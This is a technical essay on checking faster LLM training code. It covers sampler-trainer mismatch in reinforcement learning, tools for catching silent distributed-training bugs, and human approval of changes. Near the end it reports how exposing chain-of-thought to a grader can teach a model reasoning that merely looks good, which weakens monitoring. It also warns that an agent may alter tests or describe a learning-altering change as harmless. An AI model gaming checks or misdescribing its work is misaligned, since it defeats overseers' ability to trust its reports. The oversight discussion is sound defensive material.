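The best evidence that rounding differences can cause a collapse comes from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026). It introduces VeXact, a sampler that shares its model code with the trainer and uses batch-invariant kernels, so that both give identical probabilities. The researchers trained a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model once with VeXact and once with vLLM, leaving everything else the same. With vLLM, the training score rose until about step 280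 and then fell from 0.574 to 0.255. The score on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training score reached 0.753 and the held-out score reached 0.534. A dense model with 1.7 billion weights was also more stable with VeXact, and this held for all three seeds in a separate experiment with another training method.

### Weighting the samples

Importance weighting doesn't require changing the sampler's or the trainer's kernels, but exact weights can be very large. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.5, the token's weight is 500, and a few such tokens can dominate an update.

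Yao and colleagues therefore proposed truncated importance sampling, which caps each token's weight at a fixed maximum, such as 2. The cap makes the update less erratic but brings back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that a fixed limit doesn't treat all tokens alike. Suppose the trainer's odds for a token are three times the sampler's. If the trainer's probability is 0.99, the ratio is only 1.02. If it is 0.1, the ratio is 2.8. A limit of 2 trims the second token and leaves the first alone, although the programs disagree equally about both, so the bias falls mostly on tokens the model was unsure of. Yu and colleagues instead use

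largest weight = 1 + *λ* × (1 − trainer's probability)

where *λ* is a setting. With *λ* = 1, the limits for the two tokens are 1.01 and 1.9. This rule had the best average score on all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

Another option is to weight a whole answer by the product of its ratios and discard the answer if the product is too large. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, compared these methods on 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time. After training with a sound method, the model should therefore solve nearly all of them. Where the table has two figures, they come from two training libraries.

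| Weights | Number format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | BF16 | 73% and 84% | collapsed |
| Truncated, per token | BF16 | 82% and 88% | collapsed |
| Per answer, outliers discarded | BF16 | 95% | stable but slow to learn |
| Per answer, exact | FP16 | 99% | stable |

Weighting also takes time if the trainer has to run an extra forward pass to get its own probabilities before the update. Qi and colleagues estimate that this pass takes about 25% of training time. They assume that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, so the extra pass adds a third to the trainer's work and makes up a quarter of the new total.

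Even perfect weights correct the update only for the trainer's version of the model, but users will get the sampler's version. In a small test in the VeXact paper, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the wrong direction after an update when vLLM was the sampler, and none did when VeXact was used instead.

### Removing the difference

Matching the kernels solves this problem too, because the trainer and the sampler then compute the same model. But matching them takes a lot of engineering and makes the sampler slower. It also restricts later optimisation, because an agent that changes the order of addition in one program has to make the same change in the other.

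Changing the number format takes much less work. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for range and fewer for precision. The next number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16. When Qi and colleagues switched both programs to FP16, the difference between them, measured over whole answers, became about 24 times smaller, and training was no slower. Training was also stable when they used 32-bit arithmetic in the sampler with a BF16 trainer, but generating text took nearly three times as long.

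The drawback of FP16 is its narrow range. Numbers above about 65,500 overflow and very small gradients round to zero, so the trainer has to multiply the loss by a large factor and then divide the gradients by the same factor. Qi and colleagues tested dense models of up to 14 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. They acknowledge that overflow could be harder to manage in extremely large models.

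### Replaying the choice of experts

Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to rounding. In each layer, a router scores the experts and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied for the last slot, a small rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the token then passes through different weights.

Ma and colleagues found that about 10% of these routing decisions differed between SGLang and Megatron, and that 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Their fix, rollout routing replay, records the sampler's choices and makes the trainer use the same experts. This cut the KL divergence of the 30-billion-weight model from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to that of the dense model.

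They then trained a fine-tuned version of the model for up to 180 steps, with one update per batch:

| Remedy | Best average score | Collapsed at step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2 | 60 |
| Truncated weights | 66.2 | 105 |
| Replay | 71.8 | – |
| Both | 70.1 | – |

Each score is the best of many checks during a single run, so the gap between the last two rows may be noise. The difference between collapsing and not collapsing is more convincing, especially because replay also prevented a collapse on a programming task and on a model from another developer.

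Replay increased the time per token by only 3.45%, but the records take up memory. The reinforcement learning software described in *Miles v0.1* (2026) stores a 32-bit number for every expert chosen in every layer. For a 10,000-token answer from a model with 48 layers and eight experts per token, that is about 15 megabytes. Replay doesn't help dense models, which have no router.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) points out that making the trainer reuse the recorded expert choices may also introduce bias, because its own router might not have picked those experts. *PR2* (2026) adds that the recorded choices go out of date as the router learns, and proposes predicting how the router will change.

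### When the sampler falls behind

Many developers save more time by letting the sampler keep generating text with old weights while the trainer computes new ones. The mismatch between the sampler and the trainer then has two sources, rounding and outdated weights, and a correction that works for one can fail for the other.

Li and colleagues tested this on a model with 600 million weights, in runs of 40 steps. The sampler used 8-bit numbers in one set of runs, and in the other it used BF16 but kept its initial weights throughout. Besides weighting, they tried score centering, which estimates the drift at each token and subtracts it. The table gives accuracy on held-out arithmetic puzzles. The untrained model scored 8.2%, and training with an up-to-date BF16 sampler raised this to 46.5%.

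| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The test had only 64 puzzles, so differences of a few points mean little. The larger gaps suggest that centering is enough for a low-precision sampler but not for an outdated one. With outdated weights, the error left after one update increases the next disagreement, which increases the next error. An 8-bit sampler is an obvious optimisation for an agent to try, but without correction it lowered the score by 20 points in this test.

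*On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, a later paper by Yao's group, likewise reports that truncated weights keep training stable with a low-precision sampler. *QaRL* (2026) instead aligns the trainer with the low-precision sampler.

### What causes the collapse?

Qi and colleagues call the number format the root cause, while Ma and colleagues blame routing for most of the instability in mixture-of-experts models. *Beyond Precision* (2026) disagrees with the emphasis on precision and treats the mismatch as an optimisation problem that a suitable learning-rate schedule can fix. It reports that neither FP16 nor a 32-bit output layer prevented collapse. The earlier studies it cites for this predate Qi's FP16 experiments, so its case against FP16 seems to rest on its own test.

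These explanations are partly compatible. A lower learning rate makes every biased update smaller, so it could prevent a collapse that rounding would otherwise have started. The VeXact comparison kept the learning rate fixed and changed only the sampler, so it is strong evidence that rounding can trigger a collapse, but it doesn't show that rounding is the usual trigger.

Researchers also disagree about whether the part of the mismatch caused by rounding grows during training. Qi and colleagues saw it grow before every collapse, even when both programs used identical weights. Li and colleagues found it roughly constant, but they measured short runs that had not collapsed, so the two groups may have observed different stages of training.

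### Testing the two programs together

Suppose an engineer accepts errors of up to 0.001 in the logarithm of a token's probability. If the trainer's values are 0.0006 above the reference and the sampler's are 0.0006 below it, both programs pass. But they differ by 0.0012 per token, so over 1,000 tokens the ratio between the probabilities they assign to the whole sequence reaches about 3.3. The problem is worse with routers, which can select different experts even when two sets of scores agree within any reasonable tolerance.

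Testing the quality of the sampler's answers doesn't reveal the problem either. Before any reinforcement learning, Qi and colleagues had the same model answer competition problems in BF16, FP16 and 32-bit arithmetic. With a long token limit, it scored 62.4%, 63.1% and 62.4% respectively on one set, so an engineer could not have predicted from these scores that BF16 training would collapse.

The test therefore has to give both programs the same text and compare their probabilities token by token. The sampler should pass on the tokens themselves, because converting its text back into tokens can split the words differently. It must also report the probabilities it used to choose them, after any adjustments.

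One comparison before training isn't enough, because the mismatch can grow during training. In Ma and colleagues' run without a remedy, the two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens by about step 60. With replay, the share stayed below 0.01%. Some training software can record such measurements without changing the update, as Swift does with its *Training Inference Mismatch* option. As a baseline, *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) reports a mismatch of 0.0008 per token for unmodified vLLM in BF16. If an agent's faster sampler produces a much larger mismatch than the old sampler did on the same model, the engineer should investigate, even if every kernel passed its own test.

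The engineer should compare the text generator's probabilities with the trainer's, and check the largest differences as well as the average. A common measure of how far each update moves the model takes both of its probabilities from the trainer, so it can miss a mismatch between the two programs. In one of the VeXact paper's vLLM runs, this measure stayed nearly flat while the score fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps.

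If the sampler also runs on old weights, a third set of probabilities helps to locate the problem. Li and colleagues compute it by running the trainer's code with the sampler's weights. Any difference between these probabilities and the sampler's is due to rounding or a fault in the code, and any difference from the current trainer's is due to the outdated weights. They also found collapses that the KL divergence on the sampler's own text did not reveal, so the score on held-out questions is worth tracking too.

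## What can be checked before and during a full-scale run?

The most direct test of a faster training program would be to do the full-scale run twice, once with the old code and once with the new, and compare the resulting models, but this is too expensive. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives the training costs of two 2024 models as about $100 million for Meta's Llama 3, which used up to 16,000 GPUs for about three months, and about $6 million for DeepSeek-V3. At Llama 3's price, a 1.5% speed-up would save $1.5 million, but a second run to check it would cost another $100 million.

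The engineer therefore has to rely on tests before the launch and on signs of trouble during the run. Each kernel may have passed its own tests, but a full-scale run also depends on code that single-GPU tests don't run, especially the code that divides the model among GPUs.

### How dividing a model goes wrong

In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of a layer's weights. Suppose one output of a layer should be 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. One GPU calculates the 8 and another calculates the 15. An all-reduce then adds the parts and gives both GPUs the total. If the code leaves out the all-reduce, one GPU continues with 8 and the other with 15. If it does the all-reduce twice, both end up with 46.

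Neither mistake crashes the program. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to validate training code. Among other faults, the system found a repeated all-reduce in code for training DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With the layers split eight ways, some weights received eight times their proper gradient. Such a fault affects only part of the model, so the loss keeps falling, and Adam's rescaling of each gradient hides much of the error.

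Lu and colleagues searched the histories of three distributed training frameworks (Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and nnScaler) and found 79 bugs in the code that splits up the work and combines the results. Splitting the work differently can also save a lot of time, as it did in the jobs used to test ASAP, so this code is a good target for an agent to optimise.

### Comparing with a single GPU

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares a training program divided across GPUs with a single-GPU version over one training step. The single-GPU version is a good reference because it has no all-reduce that could be wrong. One GPU can't hold a full-sized model, so the comparison uses a smaller one.

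1. Both programs start from the same weights and process the same batch.
2. TTrace records what goes into and comes out of each component of the network, such as an attention layer, in the forward and backward passes. It also records the gradients and the updated weights.
3. It reassembles the pieces from different GPUs into complete arrays. If two GPUs disagree about values that should be identical, it has already found a fault.
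4. It compares each complete array with the matching one from the single GPU.

TTrace sets the tolerance by rerunning the single-GPU program with its inputs changed by about as much as rounding would change them, then measuring how much the difference has grown at each layer. In tests with up to 128 layers, the difference stayed within a small multiple of BF16's rounding unit. The two real bugs that the researchers plotted caused errors of around a hundred times that unit.

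A fault in one layer can make every later layer look wrong. TTrace locates the fault by overwriting each component's input with the same values in both programs, so that only the faulty component gives a different output.

One of the bugs affected the code that looks up a vector of numbers for each token. The loss curve took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the correct one by 3%, whereas TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. An engineer who investigated smaller gaps would have noticed the bug sooner, but would also have wasted time on harmless gaps.

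TTrace detected all 11 known bugs that the researchers reproduced from Megatron-LM and a related NVIDIA library. One of these bugs had stopped the weights from updating. TTrace also found three new bugs, which NVIDIA confirmed.

These results cover only the settings and batch in each test. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) points out that comparing two programs' results gives empirical evidence of equivalence, not a proof. The tests can also miss a bug that appears only at full size, because the reference has to fit on one GPU. Keeping part of the reference in CPU memory allows a larger model but is slower.

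### Proving that the division is correct

TrainVerify looks for a proof that covers every possible input. It starts from two descriptions of the same training step. One describes the model as if it ran on a single device. The other is the execution plan, which lists each GPU's operations and data transfers.

TrainVerify replaces the numbers with symbols and uses an automatic solver to check whether the GPUs' combined results always equal the single-device result. For the two-GPU layer above, the solver has to show that both GPUs end up with *x*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub>, whatever the four values are. If they don't, the solver produces an example where the results differ.

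Writing out every entry of a large model this way would be hopeless. TrainVerify therefore works with much smaller arrays that the plan divides in the same way, and Lu and colleagues prove that the result carries over to the full size. It also cuts the training step into stages, proves each one separately and then links the proofs. This took the following times on one server:

| Model | GPUs in the plan | Time to verify |
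|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 512 | 0.5 hours |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 512 | 7.5 hours |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8,192 | 47 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 design, 16 billion | 128 | 0.5 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 design, 236 billion | 512 | 3.5 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 2,048 | 31 hours |

Two days of verification on one server takes little time and compute compared with the three-month run on thousands of GPUs that follows. It is too slow for an agent that tries dozens of plans a day, but the agent can use short tests to choose a plan and then have only that one verified.

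Lu and colleagues also reproduced 14 real bugs in a small version of Llama 3 split across eight GPUs. TrainVerify caught all 14, each within a minute. It also found new faults in nnScaler. In one, the plan split long texts into parts without splitting the matching table of word positions, so the model treated each part as the beginning of a text.

The proof assumes that the single-device description is correct. If that description averages the loss wrongly, TrainVerify will pass a divided program that makes the same mistake. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and doesn't cover the kernels, the software that carries data between GPUs or the program's memory management. TrainVerify needs a framework that writes out its full plan, as nnScaler does, and doesn't work directly with Megatron-LM.

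TTrace covers some of these gaps because it runs the real program, including its kernels and communication. A sensible order is to verify the plan with TrainVerify first, if the framework allows it, and then run the program that carries out the plan and use TTrace to compare it with a single-GPU version.

### What a short trial run misses

Many engineers would also do a short trial run, training for a hundred steps or so to see whether the loss falls, but Amazon's experience suggests that this misses many faults. Plumbline found 61 faults in three frameworks while Amazon was preparing to train five newly released models. Of the 61 faults, 32 were silent, and at least 16 of those were in programs that had passed the trial runs.

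Some of the silent faults came from memory-saving options, which are also natural choices for an agent looking for speed. One option updated the weights directly in BF16, at a learning rate of 0.000005. In a sample of weights that should have changed in one step, 92% kept their old values because of rounding. Near 0.02, BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.000005 gives the old number back. The loss looked normal because the remaining weights still learned. Plumbline catches this fault by recalculating the update in 64-bit arithmetic.

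Another fault was in the data. When a model learns to answer questions, the code marks which tokens count towards the loss. Plumbline found that the code for GLM-5.3-Flash didn't mark the end-of-reply token, so training never taught the model when to finish an answer. This fault can't be seen in the loss, because the loss doesn't include that token.

To check the model's own calculations, Plumbline takes the first few layers of the real model, enough to include every type of layer, and trains them for one step. It then compares the gradients with those of a plain 32-bit version on a CPU. The code fails the check if the difference is more than four times the normal variation. In the experiments the researchers examined, fault-free code reached 3.44 times that variation, and the mildest detected fault measured 4.35. The gap is narrow, so a slightly milder fault could pass.

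Amazon validated these programs on at most 16 machines with eight GPUs each, so the count of 61 provides little evidence about faults that appear only on thousands of GPUs.

### Starting in stages

An engineer can look for such faults by increasing the size of the job in stages. Running a few full-width layers on one machine tests the kernels on arrays of the real size. Running the complete model on several machines also tests the network and the code that passes data between groups of layers. A few hundred training steps on the whole cluster then test everything together. In a $100 million run of 350,000 steps, 500 steps are about 0.14% of the total and cost about $140,000.

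Earlier models can also serve as stages. Moonshot found the exploding attention scores in a 53-billion-weight model and added QK-Clip before training Kimi K2.

The loss at the first step is a useful check. An untrained model should give every token about the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its loss should be close to the natural logarithm of 50,000, which is 10.8. A model that starts from trained weights should begin at the loss those weights gave before.

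This check would have helped in a case at Amazon. A program loaded gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, with the rows and columns of some matrices swapped. The matrices were square, so nothing crashed. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, which is worse than the 12.2 expected from guessing evenly among 200,000 tokens. The loss then fell, and the program passed the trial run because Plumbline's rule for trial runs checked the stability of training and not the value of the loss.

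Later in the run, the engineer can compare the loss with a prediction from smaller runs. If the predicted loss at step 50,000 is 2.10 and the engineer allows a 1% error, a loss above 2.121 triggers an investigation. A 1% margin catches serious failures but can miss smaller ones that waste a lot of compute. With the exponent from Moonshot's AdamW experiments, making up for a loss 1% too high would take about 20% more compute. A loss that stays just under the limit for thousands of steps therefore deserves attention too.

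For a behaviour-preserving optimisation, the engineer can get a much more precise comparison from the run itself. Most runs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else needed to continue. The old and new code can start from the same checkpoint and train on the same batches for 200 steps. Doing this at ten points in a 350,000-step run takes 2,000 extra steps with the old code, or about 0.6% of the total. The comparison tests the new code at full size and on weights from throughout training.

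This comparison can show whether an optimisation that changes the training dynamics does immediate damage, but not whether it is worthwhile, because the version that is ahead after 200 steps may end up behind.

Engineers also watch the gradient norm, which is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries. A sudden rise can be a sign of instability. But a single norm for the whole model hides faults in small parts of it. If one layer normally contributes 0.1% of the sum of squares and its gradient becomes eight times too large, the sum rises by 6.3% and the norm by only 3.1%. Tracking each layer's norm separately would show the factor of eight.

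These checks help only if someone looks at the results. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the loss of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, had not improved for seven days when a developer noticed. Software can flag a flat loss within hours.

### Rules that a healthy run obeys

*Training with Confidence* takes its main example from BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that Hugging Face and its partners trained in 2022. The run used 384 GPUs for three and a half months. Tensor parallelism split the large layers across GPUs, but every GPU kept a full copy of some small layers, and these copies should have stayed identical.

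A bug in the optimiser caused copies of the same layers on different GPUs to diverge. Training programs often clip the gradient, which means shrinking it when its norm exceeds a limit. For the copied layers, the optimiser clipped the gradient only on the first GPU, so the copies received different updates. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers noticed the problem only after ten days, while investigating something else.

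The damage would have become obvious once someone merged the copies to use the model. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, and merging its copies raised the validation loss by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and 3.1% after 4,000.

Comparing the copies from time to time would have exposed the bug almost at once. The researchers call a rule of this kind, such as "these copies stay identical", a training invariant. Their tool, TrainCheck, learns such rules from programs that are known to work:

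1. It runs the healthy programs and records their function calls and the changes to the weights and the optimiser.
2. It proposes rules that fit the records, for example that a call to the optimiser must change the weights.
3. It works out when each rule applies. The rule about identical copies, for example, must not apply to layers that the GPUs have split.
4. It checks the rules during a new run and reports any violation.

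To save time, TrainCheck compares hashes, short codes calculated from the weights, instead of storing the weights themselves. Two hashes match only if the weights are the same in every digit.

The researchers tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors, including BLOOM's. It detected 18 of them within one step of the fault taking effect. Alarms based on the loss, accuracy and gradient norm detected two, both in models that had stopped learning entirely. TrainCheck missed the errors in two programs, one that miscalculated how many steps to train for and another that left some weights out of its checkpoints.

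The researchers also ran TrainCheck on programs with no known bugs, where any alarm is a false one. Its false-positive rate stayed below 2% when it had five or six healthy programs to learn from. But in a faulty program, a single fault can violate many rules, and some of the reported violations will be irrelevant. For one faulty program, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, about half of them genuine. The researchers say the rest were easy to dismiss.

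Checking 100 rules usually slowed realistic programs by less than 2%, but even that could cancel the 1.5% speed-up from METR's best agent. An engineer can save much of that time by comparing the copies only every few hundred steps, because copies that have diverged will still differ at the next comparison.

A more serious limitation is that TrainCheck can't inspect kernels or other code written in lower-level languages, and it interferes with PyTorch's compiler. Those are the parts an agent is most likely to have changed. TrainCheck may still detect the effects of a faulty kernel if they make copies of the weights differ, but not if the kernel produces the same numerical error on every GPU.

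Rules learned from old programs can also reject a deliberate change. Near the end of training, GPT-5.5's speedrun program stops updating a large part of the network, which would break a rule that every step must change those weights. Somebody then has to decide whether the rule or the new code is wrong.

### Keeping a way back

If a check fails during the run, the engineer can roll back to an earlier checkpoint and continue with the old code. The cost depends on how long the fault went unnoticed. A $100 million run lasting 90 days costs about $1.1 million a day. BLOOM's fault took ten days to notice, and losing that much time would cost about $11 million.

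Keeping only the newest checkpoints is risky, because a slow fault may already have affected all of them. Keeping one from every few days of the run solves this. A checkpoint of the largest Llama 3, with 405 billion weights, takes about 5.7 terabytes if the program stores 14 bytes per weight: two for the BF16 weight, four for a more precise copy and eight for Adam's estimates. Thirty such checkpoints take about 170 terabytes, which is a minor expense for a run of this size.

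A rollback also relies on code that engineers seldom test. Plumbline found that a program for GLM-5.3-Flash lost the optimiser's step count when it resumed from a checkpoint. The resumed run's loss then differed by up to 3.7% from an uninterrupted run's, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. Engineers can catch such faults by comparing, bit for bit, everything the program has in memory right after saving with what it has right after loading.

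The old code also has to be able to read the new code's checkpoints. An agent may, for example, have saved memory by storing Adam's estimates in 8 bits instead of 32, and the old code may be unable to load them. It's better to discover this before the run than during an emergency.

Rollbacks are not rare in difficult runs. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues count 17 loss explosions in the training of Meta's OPT-175B. A loss explosion is easy to notice, but an optimisation that changes the training dynamics may do harm so gradually that nobody can tell which checkpoint was the last good one. The harm may become clear only when the learning rate falls near the end of the run, and by then restarting from the beginning costs almost as much as a new run.

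### A training error outside the loss

Some errors change what the model learns to do without changing the loss or the score. Anthropic has disclosed one that affected several models, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers.

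Developers can read a model's reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. The reasoning is more trustworthy if reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, because if the grader also sees the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader.

Redwood writes that Anthropic accidentally showed the model's reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of episodes when training Claude Mythos Preview. The same technical error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error of the same kind had also affected Opus 4.6, in far fewer episodes near the end of training. Redwood doesn't attribute either error to AI-written code or to an attempt to make training faster.

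Comparing losses or speeds would not have revealed the problem, because the program ran, the grader returned scores and the model learned to raise them. The grader was receiving information it wasn't supposed to have, and a test can find that only if somebody has written down what the grader is allowed to receive.

Redwood suggests having a person read 100 random examples of exactly what the grader received. If 8% of examples contain the reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 contains it is 0.92<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected less than 0.01% of examples, so a sample of 100 would have had less than a 1% chance of including one.

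A program can test far more examples by changing the reasoning in each finished episode, leaving the rest alone and rescoring the episode with the grader. If the score changes by more than the grader's normal variation, the grader is using the reasoning. The same method could check for other things that a faster data pipeline might let through by mistake, such as the correct answer to a problem.

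Redwood estimates that noticing the error in the earlier models should have taken a few hours of work, and that building a reliable process to prevent it should have taken a couple of weeks. These figures are rough, because Redwood describes its account of what happened inside Anthropic as speculation. Redwood also notes that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its safety case, which may be why nobody had made this check a priority.

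### Who approves a change?

Careful checking takes people's time, and AI systems now write code much faster than people can. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Reviewing all of it as closely as before would take eight times as long. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck to AI development if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes.

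As part of its response, Anthropic has Claude review every proposed change before it enters the codebase. When Anthropic applied this review retrospectively, it found that the review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs, so the review is clearly useful. But it would have missed the rest, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms it would have raised.

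The result may not carry over to training code, because every bug in that analysis had caused an incident that somebody noticed, whereas a silent training fault may never be noticed. An AI reviewer may also miss the same kinds of errors as the AI that wrote the code. It's therefore safer to use AI review alongside tests that run the program than in place of them.

When an agent produces hundreds of versions, automated tests can compare every update with a reference and apply the same tolerance to the last version as to the first, while a human reviewer who gets tired will start to skim. For behaviour-preserving changes, a reference exists and there is a definite answer to whether the new version matches it, so there is little reason to have a person approve each change, provided that the agent can't alter the tests.

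Changes to learning are different because somebody has to decide what the company is willing to accept. A test can show that 4-bit training raises the loss by 1% and shortens the run by a quarter, but a person has to judge whether that is a good exchange for a model with a particular purpose, and whether enough has been done to look for harm that the loss doesn't measure. The speedrun's maintainer, for example, would have rejected some of the agents' changes even though they did reduce the measured time.

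Human approval is worth little, however, if the reviewer has too many changes to check each one carefully. Engineers can reduce the number by having software send a change to a person only if it lowers the precision of any calculation or fails to reproduce the old code's updates within a strict tolerance. Other changes go through the automated tests. The agent shouldn't do the sorting, because it may describe a change that affects learning as a harmless rewrite.

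Amazon divides the work in a similar way. With Plumbline, an AI agent chooses which tests to run and looks for the causes of failures, but it can't change the rules for passing. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records. A person approves the test plan, decides on critical changes such as fixes that alter what a test covers, and confirms every fault. Amazon wants to automate more of this work as its collection of tests grows.

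Before approving an optimisation that changes how the model learns, the approver needs to see results from several seeds and model sizes, the largest loss increase that the evidence can't rule out, and the checkpoint from which the old code can resume training. If the new code has reached the target only on small models, the approver can approve a run at the next size up, but not yet the full-scale run.
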